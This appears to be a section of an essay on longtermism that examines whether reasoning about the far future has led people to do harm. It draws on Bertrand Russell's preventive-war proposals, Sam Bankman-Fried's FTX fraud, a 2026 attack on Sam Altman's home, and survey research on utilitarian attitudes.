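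Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that a government planning for the long term should judge a risky policy together with the other risks society will face, and that some policies which look too dangerous alone will then be acceptable. For example, many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, but a hundred such tosses have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. A state that tries many new vaccines or safety rules can likewise expect its successes to make up for its failures.

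The comparison works less well for coercion. A gambler who loses one toss can win the next, but someone the state wrongly imprisons isn't compensated when another policy succeeds. The bets also have to be independent, and small enough that the gambler can survive losing them. A surveillance system that could make a tyranny permanent is more like a bet that could ruin the gambler, because later successes couldn't make up for the loss.

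Whether a government can undo a measure also affects whose agreement it needs. Schmidt and Barrett report the political theorist Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments don't really rule future people, because future people can repeal their laws. If he is right, a government that makes repeal impossible does rule future people, who had no say in the matter. Licensing the companies that make DNA leaves later voters free to drop the licences. A standby system of cameras in every home might leave them the same legal right, but they would have to exercise it against officials who could watch them organise.

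## Has reasoning of this kind led people to do harm?

Singer's and Torres's warnings are partly predictions about how people will behave if they believe the long run outweighs everything else. To test them against real cases, we have to ask whether someone held the view, whether they gave it as their reason, and whether it caused what they did. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. A financier may sincerely want to save humanity and still steal to stay rich. Someone may commit an attack in humanity's name but be driven more by illness or rage.

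### Russell and the American monopoly

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell campaigned against war for much of his life, but between 1945 and 1948 he repeatedly argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and Russell correctly expected the Soviets to build them within a few years. He thought a war between two nuclear powers would destroy civilisation, and that lasting peace required a world government with its own armed forces.

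In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell proposed in a popular magazine that willing countries form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. He argued that war would be justified if the Soviets still refused after being given time to consider, and added that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". He later linked the threat of war to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviets rejected.

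Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, finds a utilitarian argument behind Russell's statements. In this argument, if the Soviets got the bomb, a war in which both sides used it was likely sooner or later. A short war in which only one side had it would do much less harm, so it was better if those were the only choices.

On this reasoning, even a small risk of a later, worse war could justify starting one early. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the early war would kill 50 million people and the later one would kill everyone, which in 1948 meant about 2.4 billion people. Starting the early war would save lives in expectation if it removed a risk of just over 2%. If 10¹⁴ future lives were also at stake, removing a risk of one in two million would be enough. Russell did not make this calculation, but he did accept an enormous loss for the sake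 of what would follow. In a private letter to an American psychiatrist, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, he predicted that the Red Army would overrun Western Europe, that most of the region's educated people would die in labour camps, and that the region would be lost to civilisation for centuries. He still wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes a call to attack at once, which Russell never made, from a call to attack only if the Soviets refused international control. He also thinks it matters whether Russell expected them to refuse. From 1945 to 1947 Russell said in public that they would probably give way, so he was not recommending a policy he expected to lead to war. Lackey sees almost no distinction, because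 the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that it would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, and could have remained socialist.

Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* defends Russell further, comparing him to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession but doesn't want him executed. In a later reply, Perkins largely agrees with Blitz and says he doesn't much mind whether people call the policy preventive war, as long as they understand what it was.

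Russell told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", so he was prepared to accept war with the Soviets if the threat he recommended failed. In an article published in January 1948 he called it "highly probable" that they would yield over atomic energy, but by May he told Marseille that he did not think they would yield without war. He still thought the war worth fighting, though he hoped he was wrong about the Soviets and would have preferred to wait if Western Europe could be defended. Perkins finds no other statement, public or private, in which Russell recommended the threat while expecting it to fail, and says that his public position softened during 1948.

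In another private letter, from September 1945, Russell wrote that only one thing could save the world, an American war on Russia followed by a world empire based on the atomic bomb. Yet he said he "should not dream of advocating" it. So he could believe that an act would have the best result without concluding that anyone should do it, at least when the act was an unprovoked attack.

### What Russell got wrong

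Russell's plan depended on a quick American victory, and Lackey shows how unlikely that was. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. An official report in 1949 concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have led the Soviets to occupy Western Europe.

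The size of the stockpile was a closely guarded secret, so Russell could hardly have known it. But when an audience member asked why he expected a short war, he replied that people who knew had told him so. Blitz adds that Russell never publicly debated the strategists of the time. The American diplomat George Kennan, for example, had warned that open threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down even when they wanted to.

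Russell's forecasts were no better. According to The Japan Times (2016), he predicted in an essay called "The Future of Mankind" that by the end of the twentieth century human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. UnHerd points out that none of these happened. Blitz describes an April 1948 article in which Russell listed six possible futures. Russell thought it unlikely that the world would settle into two stable blocs and highly improbable that Russia would return to capitalism. The blocs lasted for about forty years, and then Russia returned to capitalism.

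The absence of nuclear war doesn't prove that the risk was small, because the world may have been lucky. It does show that Russell had left out, or given too little weight to, a path that humanity could survive. He had described a milder policy in the October 1945 magazine article. The United States could keep its bombs for the time being and protect any country that joined an alliance and agreed not to make its own. Perkins sees this as anticipating NATO by four years. Russell called it "less desirable and less effective" than his confederation, but it resembles what Western governments actually did.

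Russell later gave conflicting accounts of this. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 he told the BBC that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He then explained that he had forgotten his earlier views when he denied holding them. In his autobiography he mentions only two statements, both from 1948, and says he had thought Russia very likely to yield, which is the opposite of what he told Marseille.

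Perkins doesn't believe that Russell had forgotten, because his 1953 denial referred to a letter, published two years earlier, in which he admitted he had hoped threats would work. He suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, wanted to distract attention from the letter to Marseille. Blitz thinks that Russell, old and exasperated, gave in to his critics' description of him. Some of those critics were on his own side, and Bone reports that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war. In his Nobel Prize speech a few weeks later, Russell joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks.

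Russell held the view and gave it as his reason, but no government carried out his proposal. Perkins reports that between 1946 and 1950 the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise attacks on the Soviet Union, but doesn't suggest that Russell inspired them. In 1950 an American security document rejected preventive war, partly because the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Russell's case shows that an intelligent and humane person can reason his way to accepting a catastrophe on bad information, but it doesn't show that such reasoning has caused one.

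### Bankman-Fried and FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 harmed many people. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor to longtermist causes. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By September it had committed about $160 million. Of the people whose arguments appear in earlier sections, Beckstead ran the fund, Aschenbrenner and Balwit worked for it, and MacAskill advised it.

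Bankman-Fried had spoken openly about taking large risks. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that donors should accept gambles that other people would refuse, because someone who spends money on himself soon gets little from having more, while a donor can go on doing good with it. That year the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth's value by creating a second one elsewhere, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new Earth did not affect the old one. Cowen objected that repeated rounds would almost certainly end in destruction. Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

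Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing Cowen's game. Ten rounds raise the expected number of Earths by 22%, but leave only one chance in 840 that any Earth survives. The game has the same structure as the devil's trades in Beckstead and Thomas's paradox.

The most direct evidence about Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud. She testified in 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian and thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility. She said he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that framework. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him, but her testimony is consistent with his interviews.

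A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge, Lewis Kaplan, sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) reports Kaplan's finding that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, saying he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments. His lawyers had complained that Kaplan stopped him from presenting evidence that he believed FTX could cover withdrawals. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports the court's answer that the fraud was complete as soon as he moved the money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it later.

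He applied for a presidential pardon the week of that ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In August, the network again reported that an appeals court in New York had ruled against him (*Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

### Did he betray the principles or follow them?

The Future Fund's team resigned within days of FTX's collapse and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. MacAskill wrote that if those involved had committed fraud, they had entirely abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He pointed to published warnings against doing harm for good ends, including his own and Ord's, and said that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought he was above those warnings.

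Torres and other critics answered that the principles had made the fraud more likely. The movement had encouraged talented young people to earn as much as possible and give it away, and MacAskill had suggested this to Bankman-Fried when he was a student. Some of its leading thinkers also taught that the stakes were astronomical and that expected value should guide people's choices. Someone who believed all this could easily think himself clever enough to ignore the warnings, especially since some writers had warned only that harmful acts almost never turn out for the best.

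MacAskill is right about what the movement's books said, and stealing from customers violates the side constraints he endorses. But the critics are right that someone could accept the goal and ignore the constraints, and Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried did. He apparently held, as a considered view, the naive consequentialism that the books warned against.

It is much harder to say whether that view caused the fraud. At trial Bankman-Fried admitted mistakes but denied stealing, so he never gave humanity's future as his reason for taking the money. Prosecutors said he took it to cover Alameda's losses, a common motive for fraud among people with no interest in moral philosophy. Judge Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew his actions were wrong but had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a Vox journalist that much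 of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said she had misunderstood him.

Bankman-Fried's beliefs probably did more to make him comfortable with enormous risks than to make him want the money. Even then, concern for the far future may have influenced him less than his willingness to maximise expected value without limits. He had planned to earn money for charity before he became known for funding longtermist projects, and a donor who wanted only to help animals or the poor could have made the same bet. The fraud also hurt the causes he supported. Some organisations lost grants the Future Fund had promised them, and the scandal damaged the wider movement's reputation.

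### An attack on an AI executive's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's offices. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that, according to the authorities, he had travelled to the city to kill Altman and had told security staff he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He faces state charges of attempted murder and arson, as well as federal charges. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). These remain allegations unless proven in court.

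In this case, there is direct evidence of a stated reason. The police say the man was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (Thubron, *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*). One section was about "our impending extinction". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay he had published online, which praised a warrior willing to kill for his ideas because he believes the world will benefit.

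If the authorities are right, the man believed humanity was in danger and gave that as his reason for the attack. But the quoted passages don't mention trillions of future lives. He invoked people who could not defend themselves, and anyone who expects AI to kill everyone now alive has a huge number of deaths to prevent, even without counting future generations. The attack is therefore evidence about what fear of extinction may lead someone to do, but only weak evidence about longtermism. If his mental health played a large part, it may be weak evidence about either.

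PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, both condemned the attack. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was contrary to everything it stood for. By its account, the man had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. He had written there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator had warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

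People who worry about extinction can commit crimes for other reasons, so not every crime connected with this subject is an example of such reasoning causing harm. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's house. Thubron reports that the police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but mentions no motive. News organisations have also linked six deaths between 2022 and 2025 to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from a Californian community concerned about dangerous AI. The reported events include a dispute with a landlord and a shoot-out during a traffic stop.

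### Caring about everyone and being willing to harm someone

Individual cases can't show whether people who care about the far future are generally more willing to do harm. Psychologists can study part of that question with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues developed in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018). They created it because earlier research had relied heavily on runaway-trolley dilemmas. Those dilemmas measure willingness to sacrifice one person for several, but not equal concern for everybody's welfare, which utilitarianism also requires.

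People taking the scale rate how far they agree with nine statements. Five measure what the researchers call impartial beneficence, for example that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to a stranger who needs one. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, for example that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if necessary to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

Among ordinary people, agreement with one set of statements was only weakly related to agreement with the other. Several other traits were related differently to each set.

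| Trait | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | Higher | Lower |
| Identification with all humanity | Higher | Lower |
| Concern for future generations | Higher | Lower |
| Psychopathic traits, below clinical level | No clear link | Higher |
| Religiosity | Higher | No clear link |

The third row counts against the idea that caring about posterity generally makes people ruthless. In Kahane and colleagues' samples, people who cared more about future generations tended to be less willing to harm one person for the sake of others. In *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike* (2024), Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and Liane Young found that Americans with unusually strong concern for people in the distant future also reported more concern for people alive today, including strangers.

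But Kahane and colleagues also tested moral philosophers, and found that the two sets of attitudes were closely associated among them. One explanation is that philosophers try to make their beliefs consistent. Someone who comes to care about everyone equally because of a theory may then accept the harms that theory permits. Committed longtermists may resemble the philosophers more than the general public, since many came to their views through explicit arguments.

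Studies of effective altruists give some reason to take seriously the possibility that this reasoning could lead people to do harm. In a 2019 Rethink Priorities survey of about 2,500 effective altruists, about 80% identified with consequentialism, mostly in its utilitarian form. *What Psychological Traits Predict Interest in Effective Altruism?* (Lucius Caviola and colleagues, 2022) found that members of the movement scored highly both on generosity towards distant strangers and on wanting to help as effectively as possible. Neither result measures willingness to hurt anyone. Many consequentialists follow firm rules against harm, and wanting a charity to be effective is very different from wanting to break the law for it.

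All of these studies rely on what people say about themselves or about imaginary cases, which may not match how they act. Someone who agrees on a questionnaire that torture could be justified may be unable to hurt anyone, and a fraudster may claim to value honesty. The correlations also don't show what causes what, since kind people may be drawn to concern for the future without that concern making them kinder.

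Surveys are even less informative about rare individuals. Suppose one committed longtermist in 10,000 would do something terrible for the sake of the future. A random sample of 2,500 would have a 78% chance of including none of them, and even if it included one, that person would hardly affect the average. Singer's warning about later followers covers such people, as well as those who have not yet joined.

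The scale's questions also concern sacrifices that would save several people, or hundreds, whereas the critics fear what people will accept when the benefit is 10¹⁴ lives. An experiment could test that fear more directly by varying, between participants, the number of future lives said to depend on the same harmful act. If willingness to do harm rose steadily with the number, the critics would have evidence that the number itself influences people's judgement, though only in imaginary cases.
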